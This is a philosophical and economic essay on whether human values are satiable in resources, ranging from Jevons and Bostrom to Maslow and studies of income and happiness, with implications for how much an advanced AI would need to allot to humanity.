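# Are Human Values Satiable? Ordinary Needs, Aesthetic and Intellectual Values, and the Design of AI

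## What it means for a value to be satiable or open-ended

A value is satiable when, beyond some amount, more resources add nothing or almost nothing to it. Drinking water is the usual example, since after a few glasses a person has no use for another. With other interests, such as the love of music or the wish to understand how the world works, people seem to keep finding new objects for as long as they live. Economists have written about this contrast since the nineteenth century because it helps to explain why people pay a lot for some things and nothing for others. Philosophers who write about advanced AI took it up more recently, because an AI system far more capable than people might one day control enormous resources, and the share that people would need depends on whether their wants have a limit.

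The claim under examination goes like this:

1. Ordinary needs, such as those for food, water and air, satiate.
2. Aesthetic and intellectual values do not satiate.
3. A value that does not satiate calls for ever more resources.
4. So human values as a whole are insatiable in resources, meaning that more resources always add something worth having, and whoever chooses the goals of advanced AI must allow for this.

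William Stanley Jevons stated both premises 1 and 2 in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871). He wrote that a quart of water a day saves a person from a miserable death, and several gallons a day are useful for cooking and washing. Past that point another gallon is worth nothing, and more still can do harm. Jevons wrote u for the total usefulness of an amount x of some good, and called the slope du/dx, the usefulness of the next small addition, the "final degree of utility" (economists now say marginal utility). He held that this slope eventually falls for every commodity. He thought it may fall all the way to zero for "simple animal requirements", but that more refined and intellectual needs are harder to fill, and that there was "hardly a limit" to the desire for "articles of taste, science, or curiosity".

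Jevons was writing about articles, the sort of thing a collector buys, and that word suggests that satisfying curiosity consumes something. The examples he takes from earlier writers differ in how much they cost. He reports Nassau Senior's view that the tastes for building, ornamenting and furnishing are "absolutely insatiable", and those tastes are expensive. He also quotes T. E. Banfield, who lectured at Cambridge in 1844 and put the pleasure of "the beauties of nature and art" at the top of the scale of wants, a pleasure that costs next to nothing when it comes from looking at a landscape.

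Alfred Marshall drew the distinction differently. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), he wrote that human wants are "countless in number", but that each is generally limited and can be satisfied. As people prosper, they come to want better quality, more choice, and things they did not want before. If Marshall is right, a person's wants taken together could be endless even though each one can be satisfied. That would support the conclusion without premise 2.

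### Bostrom's distinction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the contrast into the discussion of AI goals. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), he separates "resource-satiable" values from "insatiable" ones, and he cites a 2010 manuscript by Carl Shulman for the suggestion that human values are largely satiable. His example of an insatiable value is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the world is better the more happiness it contains. On that view, one more happy mind adds the same value whether 10 happy minds already exist or 10 billion. The contrast appears again in Bostrom's later paper with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, the fourth draft of which dates from 2018.

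The distinction matters to Bostrom because of what it implies for a designer who is unsure of getting an AI's goals right. If human values are satiable and the AI controls astronomical resources, it may be more important that the AI gives them some weight than that it gives weight to nothing else. He illustrates this with an AI that has 10^11 galaxies and wants mostly paperclips, but also has a weak interest in pleasing other AIs elsewhere in the universe, a few of which care slightly about humans. After several discounts of 99% each, he still arrives at a thousand galaxies set aside for people. (The formula in the paper seems to support a hundred, since with his chosen weight of 0.1 the AI would trade away 10^8 galaxies, not 10^9. For anyone whose values are satiable, the slip hardly matters.)

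In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) propose a policy aim they call epsilon-magnanimity. If a minute fraction of total resources could satisfy a value, and nobody much opposes that value except on grounds of cost, it should get that fraction. They calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it would pay every person alive $40,000 a year. They argue that for a rich enough state, the difference between giving 0% and 0.1% matters far more than the difference between giving 0.1% and 10%.

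Bostrom and his co-authors list basic welfare, income guarantees and "aesthetic or sentimental projects" among the values that might qualify as satiable. Including aesthetic projects is in tension with the four-step argument, which depends on aesthetic values being insatiable. They say only that such projects may qualify, and they do not argue the point, but their list shows that a person can take the distinction seriously and still count at least some aesthetic values as satiable.

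### Enough for now, enough for a lifetime, enough for whom

Someone who is full after dinner will still want breakfast, so "food satiates" is a claim about how much a person wants in a given period. Jevons made a similar qualification about clothes, writing that beyond a certain number of suits, people hardly want another "unless it be for subsequent use". He thought that one pound of bread a day keeps a person from starving, that a second brings comparative plenty, and that a third begins to be superfluous. Two pounds a day for 80 years comes to 58,400 pounds, and a person who lived for 800 years would eat ten times as much. Much longer lives are relevant here because Bostrom and colleagues take seriously the possibility that advanced AI would free human lifespans from biological ageing. Total demand is the daily limit times the number of days times the number of people. If either of the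 last two can grow without end, even an ordinary need like food will use resources without end, whether or not people's tastes become more refined.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of concluding that a value is satiable because someone has had enough of it for now. A museum visitor may be unable to look at one more picture after three hours, but that is very weak evidence that a lifetime of pictures would be too many.

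What counts as "enough" also depends on whether we measure desire, benefit to the person, or value in itself. Jevons did not separate the first two. He wrote that economics treats people "as they are", so anything a person desires and works for must have utility for that person. A few pages later he identified utility with the addition to a person's happiness. But what people desire can differ from what is good for them. A gambler may badly want another round that will do him no good, and a bored student may want no more geometry long before further lessons would stop benefiting her. Some philosophers also hold that certain things, such as knowledge or great art, are good in themselves, so that a world containing more of them is better even if nobody wants them or gains by them.

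Premises 1 and 2 can be true of one of these and false of another. A hedonistic utilitarian with modest tastes might find that all her own wants are easily satisfied, and still believe that ten times the resources would make the world ten times better, because they would support ten times as many happy people. She thinks there is a limit to what is good for each person but not to what is good in itself. What people buy is most directly evidence about their desires. Drawing conclusions from it about their welfare takes further assumptions, and still more are needed for conclusions about the value of the world.

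### Four shapes of value

"More always helps" can mean several different things, and a little mathematics helps distinguish them. Let R be an amount of resources, in any convenient unit, and consider four ways value might depend on R.

If a value is capped, as in min(R, 10), each unit of R adds the same amount of value until R reaches the satiation point of 10, and further units add nothing.

The function 1 − e^(−R/10) is bounded but never full. It climbs towards 1 and never gets there. At R = 10 it stands at 0.63, at R = 50 at 0.993, and every further unit adds something, although soon the something is too small to care about. (Economists know this shape as constant absolute risk aversion.)

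With ln(1+R), the natural logarithm, each unit again adds less than the one before, but the total has no ceiling. Once R is large, every doubling adds about 0.69, so going from one million units to two million is worth about as much as going from one thousand to two thousand.

If value is linear, equal to R itself, doubling the resources doubles the value. The values of Bostrom's utilitarian are linear, provided that each new happy mind requires the same resources as the last.

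Suppose each valuer can choose between 10 units for certain and a coin toss that pays 1,000 units or nothing. The coin toss is worth half the value of 1,000 units, since zero resources have zero value under all four functions.

| Shape of value | Formula | Ceiling | Value of a sure 10 | Value of a 50% chance of 1,000 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped | min(R, 10) | 10, reached at R = 10 | 10 | 5 | sure 10 |
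| Bounded but never full | 1 − e^(−R/10) | 1, never reached | 0.63 | 0.50 | sure 10 |
| Unbounded, diminishing | ln(1+R) | none | 2.40 | 3.45 | gamble |
| Linear | R | none | 10 | 500 | gamble |

(The units of value differ from row to row, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.)

The valuer in the logarithmic row has steeply diminishing returns but still gambles. Diminishing marginal value is therefore not the same as satiation, although writers have often conflated them. In *Principles of Economics*, Marshall called the regularity he described the "law of satiable wants or of diminishing utility", as if they were the same.

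The rows differ in whether the valuer will always accept a risk if the prize is large enough. The logarithmic valuer prefers the coin toss to a sure 10 once the prize exceeds 120. The bounded valuers refuse the toss whatever the prize, because half of their ceiling is less than the value they get from 10 units. Their refusal depends on how much the safe option provides. If the sure amount is 2 and the prize is large enough, the capped valuer compares a value of 2 with 5, the never-full valuer compares 0.18 with about 0.50, and both gamble. So someone with satiable values is cautious only once the safe option provides more than half of everything they could want, and may take quite extreme risks while they are still poor.

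The test also casts some doubt on an argument in Bostrom's draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), which calls human values "quite resource-satiable" on the ground that we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. We probably would, but both options contain one galaxy on average, so a linear valuer is indifferent between them and anyone with diminishing returns takes the sure galaxy. That includes the logarithmic valuer, who is insatiable but, counting in galaxies, prefers the sure one by 0.69 to 0.05. Bostrom and colleagues similarly observe that most people would rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten. They offer this as a case of diminishing marginal utility, which is all it supports. Preferences like these are good evidence that people's values are not linear in resources. Evidence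 of a ceiling would have to come from a different question, such as whether any number of galaxies, at even odds, would tempt a person to stake the ones they already have.

Still, Bostrom's practical conclusion holds up better than the example does. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that humanity could in principle reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars. If human value is the logarithm of the number of stars in use, then at the higher figure a thousandth of the stars yields 85% of the value of having them all (39.1 against 46.1), compared with 0.1% on a linear view. So for deciding how much humanity needs from a very large but finite stock, logarithmic value behaves much like satiable value. The two also treat long shots similarly. To prefer a 1% chance of a prize over a sure 10 units, someone with logarithmic values would need the prize to be about 10^104 units, which is more than the number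 of atoms in the observable universe. Whether value has a ceiling matters at moderate odds and large stakes, but it makes little difference in many other choices.

### What economists assume when they assume non-satiation

Textbook economics assumes non-satiation, which sounds like a flat denial of premise 1. In its usual "local" form, the assumption is that for any bundle of goods a consumer might hold, there is another bundle, as close to the first as you like, that the consumer prefers. Its role is modest and technical. It guarantees that consumers spend their whole budget, since anyone with money left over could buy a slightly better bundle, and the standard proof that competitive markets leave no mutual gains unexploited relies on it.

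The assumption can hold even if nobody wants endless bread, because the better bundle can contain the same amount of bread and slightly better shoes. This is roughly Marshall's picture of limited wants on a lengthening list. The assumption concerns only preference, so it does not imply that richer consumers are happier. It is also compatible with a ceiling on value. Of the four shapes, only the capped one violates it, from R = 10 upwards. The bounded but never full shape satisfies it everywhere, since one more unit always adds something, but a valuer with this shape still refuses the coin toss however large the prize.

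The last three shapes all rank guaranteed amounts of resources the same way, with more always better, so watching people choose more over less can never show which of the three they have. To find out, one has to see them take or refuse gambles, or give up something else they care about to get more. Non-satiation is therefore much too weak an assumption to support the claim that human values are insatiable in resources. People can easily have insatiable values in the sense that they always prefer a little more, but this has few consequences. The sense that matters for a powerful AI is that the extra resources are worth fighting over or gambling for.

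### How an interest can be open-ended and cheap

An interest is open-ended if it never runs out of new worthwhile objects, whatever resources they require. Suppose someone loves number theory, and there is always another theorem worth understanding. Her interest is open-ended, but she would have little use for a thousand times the resources. She needs paper, books, a warm room, some colleagues and perhaps a computer. Beyond that, her progress depends on hours of attention, and a second warm room would not give her more of them. Her demand for resources therefore looks much like the appetite for bread. Her daily need is roughly constant, so the total grows only with the length of her life and the number of people like her.

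Philip Wicksteed argued in *The Common Sense of Political Economy* (1910) that the economic principle of declining marginal significance applies to the "opportunities, or supports of desired experiences" and never to the experiences themselves. On this view, a second concert hall in a small town adds less than the first did, but it does not follow that the next concert will matter less to the audience than the last one. Knowing the value of additional equipment does not settle how many experiences are worth having, or vice versa.

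An infinite series of new objects can have a finite total cost. If the first object costs 1 unit, the next a half, the next a quarter, and so on, the total never exceeds 2 units. Real costs may behave differently. If each discovery in some field needs a larger instrument than the one before, a person who wants to keep discovering will need more resources every year, and premise 3 is true for that field. Conversely, a satiable want can be very expensive, as when a town wants one cathedral or a country wants to land one crew on Mars.

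The four-step argument therefore has a gap, because premises 2 and 3 are plausible under different meanings of "does not satiate". Premise 2 is plausible when the phrase means that art and inquiry keep offering new objects, while premise 3 is plausible when it means that further resources keep adding value, which makes the premise close to a tautology. The conclusion follows only if the phrase has the same meaning in both premises, and the examples that make premise 2 attractive (another poem, another proof) are mostly ones where extra resources would do little. A defender of the argument could try to close the gap for particular pursuits by showing that they require more resources as they go on, or that large amounts of resources keep improving them. The defender would not need many successes, since a single value that is insatiable in resources may make the whole insatiable.

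## Ordinary needs and the idea of enough

Premise 1, that ordinary needs satiate, sounds like the safest step in the argument, and the idea is very old. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, the Greek philosopher Epicurus divided desires into natural and groundless ones (some translators write "vain"). He considered some natural desires necessary for happiness, bodily ease or survival, and the rest merely natural. He thought that whatever is natural is easy to get and that only worthless things are hard to get.

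Epicurus thought pleasure had a limit because he defined it as the absence of pain in the body and of trouble in the soul. Pain cannot fall below zero, so someone who is not hungry, cold or afraid already has as much pleasure as anyone can have. Once hunger is gone, he argued, plain food gives as much pleasure as an expensive diet. He wanted people to be content with little when they do not have much, but he did not recommend poverty, and he thought that those who need luxury least enjoy it most.

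Anyone who thinks that a good meal does more than end hunger will reject this definition of pleasure and the upper limit that follows from it. Epicurus remarks that people choose the more pleasant food, not just the larger portion. If all adequate food gives the same pleasure once hunger has gone, it is unclear what makes one dish more pleasant than another. He may mean only that tasty food is a more pleasant way of getting from hungry to full. So he makes a good case in his letter that people want a limited quantity of food, but a much weaker case that their desire for quality is also limited.

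Aristotle argued in *Politics* that the property a good life requires has a limit, because riches are instruments for running a household or a state, and no craft uses instruments unlimited in number or size. A weaver with one pair of hands has little use for a hundred looms. Aristotle was disagreeing with the poet Solon, who had written that riches have no limit. He thought trade for profit does lack a limit, because its aim is to accumulate coin and there could always be more coin. He pointed out that a person can wear a shoe or exchange it. Someone soon has enough shoes to wear but may never have enough to sell.

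Aristotle recognized that people want wealth without end. He thought they confuse the two kinds of acquisition because both use the same property, and because people intent on living rather than on living well have unlimited desires and seek unlimited means to satisfy them. His limit therefore applies to how much wealth benefits people, not to how much they want. It also depends on his idea of a good life. He counted slaves among the household's instruments, so "enough" by his standard was not modest and depended on enslaving other people.

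He also makes a remark about medicine that bears on premise 3. He says that physicians pursue health without limit, as every art pursues its own end, but that the end limits the means. If so, an aim can be unlimited while the resources it requires are not. This is convincing for any single treatment, since a drug has a best dose and ten times that dose may kill. But there is no obvious best number of drugs, laboratories or surgeons. A limit on each means does not limit their total, especially when people keep inventing new ones.

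### Principles that people can fully meet

Much of the modern discussion of satiability in political philosophy goes back to Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz called a principle satiable if its demands can be met so fully that nothing could satisfy it more. Edward (2022), in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?*, reports that Raz considered the principle of making people happy satiable and the principle of maximising pleasure not, and that he criticised utilitarians for reading the first as the second. Presumably the reason is that a person can be happy even if a more pleasant life is imaginable, whereas any total of pleasure could be larger.

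Raz also claimed that all the ideals at the foundation of morality and politics are satiable. He admitted that he could support this only by showing that one popular candidate is satiable, which is weak evidence for a claim about all of them. Edward suggests a more general reason. If people ought to do only what they can do, then they must be able to fulfil any fundamental principle completely.

Edward then argues that Raz cannot maintain this view, given what Raz later wrote about a lifeguard with three people drowning on one side and two on the other. Raz held that the lifeguard has reason to save all five, and should go to the three because that comes closest to full compliance. Edward thinks that because Raz accepts a demand the lifeguard cannot meet, he cannot rule out insatiable principles either. Edward seems to confuse being satiable with being achievable with the means at hand. "Rescue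 everyone who is drowning" is completely fulfilled once nobody is left in the water, and a second lifeguard might have been enough to achieve that. Hunger is likewise satiable even in a famine, because enough food would satisfy it. But "maximise pleasure" could never be completely fulfilled, however many people helped.

In *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons*, Huseby (2017) distinguishes between whether a principle is satiable and whether the value behind it is, a distinction that writers after Raz have tended to blur. The principle that everyone should have enough of some good is satiable whatever the good is, because whoever adopts it chooses a stopping point. Utilitarianism is not satiable, since there can always be more utility. A value is satiable only if a person can have all of it. Huseby's main case is autonomy, the ideal of living by one's own judgments. He grants that a person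 can be entirely free from coercion. But a person could always have more options or better powers of deliberation, even if the additions eventually stop making any practical difference.

Premise 1 is about values. A government may set a poverty line and stop paying benefits to people above it, but this does not show that more money would stop helping them.

*Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift* (Nielsen, 2017) defends the stronger view that justice is complete once everyone has enough. Critics often imagine a society where some people are at level 5 and others at level 1,000, and ask how anyone could be indifferent to the gap. Nielsen replies that if level 5 already includes a stable income, decent housing, good health and good schools for one's children, then having 200 times all that is meaningless. He concludes that above some level of well-being, more resources bring people no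 benefit relevant to justice, however strongly they want them.

This is a good objection to using numbers carelessly, but lacking a sensible scale for very good lives does not show that lives cannot get better. The phrase "relevant to justice" also limits the argument. A person who lived to 200 in perfect health might have had no claim in justice to the last hundred years, but could still have gained a great deal from them.

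A value can be satiable without changing abruptly at its limit. Cato and Chung (2025), in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, compare two ways in which autonomy might depend on resources. Autonomy is satiable in both, since it rises with resources up to a threshold and is constant afterwards, but in the second it also jumps by 100 at the threshold. If the threshold is 10 units, someone with 9.9 units has 9.9 of autonomy in both cases, and the last tenth of a unit raises this to 10 in the first and 110 in the second. Cato and Chung use the comparison against Nielsen, who had appealed to satiable values to excuse the abrupt judgments that theories of "enough" tend to produce. Bodily needs are usually closer to the first case, since the last mouthful of a meal doesn't abruptly change anyone's life.

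People also say "enough" well before they are satiated. Hurka (2014), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, discusses Michael Slote's example of someone who has had a good lunch and is no longer hungry, but would still enjoy a chocolate bar that she could get nearby for free. It seems quite reasonable for her not to bother. She regards what she has as enough, although she could have more pleasure. Hurka finds this attitude attractive for subjective values such as pleasure, but not for values such as knowledge and achievement. If he is right, the contrast between ordinary and higher values is partly about when it is reasonable to stop, and it could hold even if more food and comfort always added a little.

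### Needs that stop and needs that grow

Abraham Maslow gave the best-known psychological version of the contrast in *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943). He drew on the physiologist Walter Cannon's account of homeostasis, the body's automatic effort to keep the blood in a constant, normal state, including its water, salt, sugar, oxygen, acidity and temperature. Maslow also cited evidence that people's appetites for particular foods are a fairly good guide to what their bodies lack.

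Homeostasis is the best evidence for premise 1 because it supplies a mechanism that does not depend on how people describe their wants. A regulated quantity has a normal range, and too little is harmful. Above that range, more also does harm, instead of merely adding no benefit. For example, an extra ten degrees of body temperature would kill a person.

Even when a need has a fixed target, such as keeping the blood in a stable state, the resources required to meet it can vary enormously. A healthy person at sea level gets oxygen just by breathing, but on Mars someone would have to build and power a machine to supply it. A person whose kidneys have failed needs dialysis several times a week to maintain a balance that other people's bodies maintain by themselves.

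According to Scientific American's *Choose Growth*, Maslow later divided all needs into two groups. Deficiency needs, such as food, safety, belonging and esteem, motivate people until they are met. Growth needs, such as the wish to understand or to develop one's abilities, get stronger as people meet them. Someone who learns a little astronomy may come to want much more of it. Maslow's distinction includes both Premise 1 and Premise 2, as claims about motivation.

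The match is not exact, however. Maslow's deficiency needs include esteem, which may depend on how a person ranks against others and so may have no fixed level that satisfies it. And a growing wish to learn astronomy is a growing motive, but it does not necessarily require a growing budget. Maslow also did not think that people meet a need once and then leave it behind. According to Scientific American, he saw development as two steps forward and one step back, with people continually returning to their basic needs. This is what one would expect if the needs for food and safety can be satisfied only temporarily.

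In *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World*, Louis Tay and Ed Diener (2011) tested parts of this picture with survey answers from more than a hundred countries. They compared whether people had met various needs, from food and shelter to respect and autonomy, with how they rated their lives and how often they had good and bad feelings. Basic needs were most closely associated with life ratings, and social ties and respect with good feelings. Each need's association with well-being depended little on whether the other needs were met. So people who lack money for food still seem to gain from friendship and respect, which is evidence against a strict order in which higher needs count only after lower ones are met.

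The study provides less evidence about satiation. A survey of whether people have had enough to eat can compare those who have with those who have not, but it cannot show whether a fourth good meal adds anything to a third. It also cannot show whether the wish to learn grows with learning, because that would require following the same people over time. The results are also correlations, and cheerful people may find it easier to make friends.

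### What household budgets show

Economists study the same question through spending. An Engel curve, named after the nineteenth-century statistician Ernst Engel, plots household spending on a good against income. Engel found that poorer families spend a larger share of their budgets on food. The usual measure is income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on a good rises when income rises by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant E and income grows by a factor m, spending grows by a factor of m^E. As people get richer, the good's share of their budget falls if E is below 1 and rises if E is above 1.

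Suppose that a household with an income of $20,000 spends $6,000 on food and $1,000 on health care, and that the elasticity stays constant at 0.25 for food and 1.5 for health care.

| Income | Food spending | Food share | Health spending | Health share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $6,000 | 30% | $1,000 | 5% |
| $80,000 | $8,485 | 10.6% | $8,000 | 10% |
| $320,000 | $12,000 | 3.8% | $64,000 | 20% |
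| $5,120,000 | $24,000 | 0.5% | $4,096,000 | 80% |

The household's spending on food never stops growing, although food looks satiable here because its share almost vanishes. Spending doubles each time income rises sixteenfold, and it would level off only if the elasticity fell to zero. An elasticity above 1, like the one for health care, cannot last forever. At an income of $8 million this household would spend all its money on health care, and beyond that it would have to spend more than it had. Elasticities measured in one range of incomes are therefore poor evidence about people thousands of times richer.

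The economic historian Robert Fogel, in *The Fourth Great Awakening and the Future of Egalitarianism* (2000), estimated elasticities of this kind for the United States from the late nineteenth century to the late twentieth. Those for food and clothing were well below 1, while those for health care, education and leisure were above 1. This is roughly what premises 1 and 2 would predict, except for health care, which most people would call an ordinary need. Fogel counted free time as something people consume, so part of the rise in leisure consists of shorter working hours rather than purchases. In 1875 doctors could do little for most diseases at any price, so part of the apparent effect of income on health spending is due to the invention of new treatments.

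Invention also makes it hard to find a satiation point by looking for where an Engel curve goes flat. If the richest households spend no more on food than slightly less rich households, they may have all the food they want, or they may want something that nobody sells yet, which a new restaurant could offer next year. A rising curve doesn't show that people want more food either, because they may be paying higher prices for better quality. Two families may eat the same number of calories while one pays ten times as much.

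### When food becomes cuisine

A household that has all the calories, protein and vitamins its members can use may keep spending more on meals. This could mean that its need for food is still unsatisfied, or that it has already met its need for nourishment and is now buying something else. Huseby's example favours the second interpretation. Imagine that you are perfectly nourished and that more vitamin D would (unrealistically) give you a nice tan. Taking it would give you the tan but would not make you better nourished.

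The need for shelter is similar. Once a house is warm, dry and quiet, that need is satisfied, and making the house drier would serve no purpose. The owner still wants improvements, such as a finer staircase, but for beauty, comfort or prestige.

This defence of premise 1 can be made to work for anything. Whenever a good keeps adding value, a defender can say that the need ended and a different want took over, so no evidence could ever count against the premise. To avoid this, the defender has to specify the need before looking at what people go on to buy. Physiologists can do this for water, salt and warmth because the body regulates them, but "decent housing" has no such independent standard. What people regard as decent tends to rise with what they and their neighbours already have, so it would be rash to assume that it has a fixed level.

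Even where we can separate a satiable need from an insatiable taste, doing so does little to support the view that people need only limited resources. If people can get enough nourishment but always want better cuisine, a household's demand for resources depends on the cuisine it wants. A better recipe may use the same flour and eggs, while a rare ingredient may take much more land. We can't predict which of these people will choose from the fact that their need for nourishment is limited.

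### Health and length of life

Health is the hardest case because it is clearly neither a luxury nor an aesthetic taste. On any given day it appears satiable. A person with no illness, pain or disability could perhaps be a little fitter, but there seems to be a limit to how healthy anyone can be. But bodies wear out. Keeping an 85-year-old as healthy as she was at 30 would take far more than keeping her that healthy at 31, if anyone knew how to do it. So the resources needed to maintain a fixed level of health may keep rising with age.

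A longer life multiplies daily needs, and it can also change how value depends on resources. Suppose each year of life can be worth at most 10, a person's years have already reached this maximum, and she can buy extra years at a constant price. She then has no reason to spend more on the years she already has, so all her further resources go into buying extra ones. Twice the resources buy twice the extra years, each worth 10. The value she gets from additional resources is therefore linear, even though her daily needs are perfectly satiable. If instead each extra year costs twice as much as the one before, n extra years cost 2^n − 1 times the price of the first. Each doubling of her resources then buys roughly one more year, so value grows roughly logarithmically.

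Epicurus would reject the assumption that more years are worth more. He compared a life to a meal, and thought that the wise seek the most pleasant time, not merely the longest. He argued that death is nothing to us because a dead person feels nothing, and that understanding this makes a mortal life enjoyable by removing the yearning for immortality. The usual reply is that death is bad because of what it takes away. Someone who would have had ten more good years has lost them even if she never feels the loss. This reply seems right for most actual deaths. It is less clear for the ten-thousandth year, because it depends on whether a person could keep finding things worth doing for so long.

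Premise 1 therefore holds only for particular bodily needs over a given period. Nobody can use more than a certain amount of water, food, air or warmth in a day, and for people in good health on a habitable planet, supplying these amounts takes few resources. The premise does not hold for the quality of what meets those needs, for health in an ageing body, or for the number of days a person lives. Oddly, this weakness in premise 1 supports the conclusion of the four-step argument. If people would always gain from more years of healthy life, and further years always require resources, then human values are insatiable in resources even if nobody cares about art or knowledge.

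## Whether more money stops improving life

Money can buy bread, medicine, free time or a telescope, so its effect on people's lives is a rough test of whether their wants as a whole can be satisfied. If every want were satiable, well-being should level off above some income, and people should be able to name a sum that would be enough. Researchers have tested both predictions, nearly always by asking people questions.

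### A plateau in feelings but not in judgments

*High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup telephone poll conducted in the United States in 2008 and 2009. The paper separated emotional well-being, which is how people feel from day to day, from life evaluation, which is what they think of their lives when they reflect on them. Interviewers measured emotional well-being with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person had felt a lot of enjoyment, worry or sadness the day before. To measure life evaluation, they asked people to place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best.

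Life evaluation rose with income up to the survey's highest bracket. People in households with more than $120,000 a year rated their lives about 0.23 of a step higher than those with $90,000 to $120,000, who rated theirs about 0.23 of a step higher than those with $60,000 to $90,000. But the share of people reporting positive feelings differed by only about a third of a percentage point between the top two groups, which could easily be chance. Kahneman and Deaton inferred that feelings stop improving somewhere in the $60,000 to $90,000 bracket, and the famous figure of $75,000 is the midpoint of that bracket. They suggested that beyond this income, more money may no longer help people do what matters most to their feelings, such as spending time with people they like and avoiding pain.

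In *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, Stevenson and Wolfers (2013) tested other researchers' claim that life evaluation stops rising once a country's income reaches somewhere between $8,000 and $25,000 a head. They compared average ladder scores with income per head in 155 countries, using Gallup surveys from 2008 to 2012. Among countries below $15,000 a head, a doubling of income went with a rise of about 0.17 standard deviations (the typical spread of people's answers) in the score. Among richer countries, the rise was about 0.47. They also compared households within each of 98 countries. Above $15,000, the score rose more steeply with income in 61 of these countries and less steeply in 37.

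### What each doubling adds

In all these comparisons, the researchers relate well-being to the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. A fixed sum always adds something, but it adds less as income rises. An extra $10,000 raises an income of $50,000 by 20%, or 0.26 of a doubling. It raises an income of $500,000 by only 2%, or 0.029 of a doubling, and so adds about a ninth as much well-being. Someone on $500,000 would need another $100,000 to gain as much as someone on $50,000 gains from $10,000.

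A logarithmic curve looks almost flat at high incomes when income is plotted in plain dollars. Stevenson and Wolfers think many earlier claims of satiation came from a quick look at graphs like this. Reading the graphs that way confuses diminishing marginal value with satiation, a confusion that Marshall's name for his law also encouraged.

### The search for a turning point

Jebb, Tay, Diener and colleagues (2018), in *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world*, found plateaus in both life evaluation and feelings. They used Gallup data on more than 1.7 million people and fitted splines, flexible curves made of joined pieces, to avoid assuming a logarithmic shape. Gallup's *Being Too Rich Can Hurt Your Chances at Happiness* gives the global turning points as household incomes of $95,000 for life evaluation, $60,000 for positive emotions and $75,000 for negative ones.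 Beyond the turning point, well-being sometimes declined slightly. According to Medical Xpress (2018), Jebb thought this might reflect the drawbacks that come with the highest incomes.

This conflicts with Stevenson and Wolfers less than it seems to. They tested whether the slope above a low cutoff, such as $15,000, was different from zero. A curve that rose to $95,000 and then stopped rising would easily pass that test, since most people above the cutoff earn less than $95,000. But a turning point at $95,000 is hard to establish in a worldwide sample, because so few households earn more than that. In a Purdue University press release, Jebb said that satiation came later in wealthier regions and suggested that people there compare themselves with richer neighbours. Researchers may also be able to follow the curve further where more people are rich. *Income raises human well-being indefinitely,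 but age consistently slashes it*, another worldwide analysis, found that the contribution of income shrinks but stays positive, with no turning point.

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, challenged the plateau in feelings by measuring them differently. He used a smartphone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults at random moments how they felt right then, on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good", and collected 1,725,994 reports. Average feelings rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of income, and the slope was almost the same above $80,000 (0.110) as below it (0.109). Life satisfaction also rose with income.

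Killingsworth suspected that yes-or-no questions had produced the earlier plateau. A person who answers "yes" to having felt happy yesterday can't give a higher answer after becoming happier. In the two studies that found a plateau, more than 70% of answers from even the poorest people were the most positive available, as were well over 80% of answers from people with high incomes. On his own scale, only 5.5% of responses were at the top.

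### The least happy fifth

Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked on the disagreement together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, went back to the smartphone data and, instead of comparing only averages, compared the least happy people at each income with the least happy at other incomes, and did the same for happier groups. These are some of the slopes they found at the lower end, where a larger number means that happiness rises faster with the logarithm of income:

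| Percentile of happiness | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 25th | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Above $100,000, happiness is statistically flat at the 5th and 15th percentiles, so it plateaus only for roughly the least happy 15 to 20% of people. In the middle of the distribution the slope hardly changes at $100,000, and among the happiest people it seems to get steeper, although the evidence for this is weaker. Kahneman and Deaton used questions that could separate a miserable day from a tolerable one but not a good day from a very good one. They therefore measured unhappiness quite well but reported the result as a finding about happiness.

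People on the plateau still have unmet wants. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that the suffering that remains above $100,000 may come from heartbreak, bereavement or depression, and someone with depression presumably wants very much to recover. A flat curve can mean that a person has enough, or that the person lacks something money can't buy. Both cases count as satiable here because more resources add nothing, but only the first is like having drunk enough water. The second could change if someone invented an effective but expensive treatment for depression, just as inventions can change an Engel curve.

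These effects are all small. Median happiness is about five points higher on a 100-point scale among people with household incomes of $250,000 than among those with $15,000. Income doubles roughly four times between those levels, so each doubling adds about 1.2 points. At this rate, an extra $10,000 adds about 0.3 of a point at $50,000 and 0.035 at $500,000, which is probably too little to notice.

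### The very rich, and the newest evidence

Ordinary surveys include very few rich people. Only 1.2% of Killingsworth's participants, about 400 people, had household incomes above $500,000, and he pooled them into one group. One of the American polls that Stevenson and Wolfers used included just eight people with incomes that high, all of whom called themselves very happy. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, who studied millionaires, point out that the top bracket in the United States General Social Survey began at $110,000 and covered 12.6% of the sample.

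*Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) compared the life satisfaction of 33,269 American adults with that of two wealthy groups from earlier studies. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?* describes the first group, of 2,129 people, as millionaires from around the world, and the second, of 49, as members of the Forbes 400, a list of the richest Americans. On a 7-point scale, people with low incomes averaged just above 4 and the wealthiest close to 6. The wealthy were clearly more satisfied than people earning over $500,000 a year, and the gap between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners.

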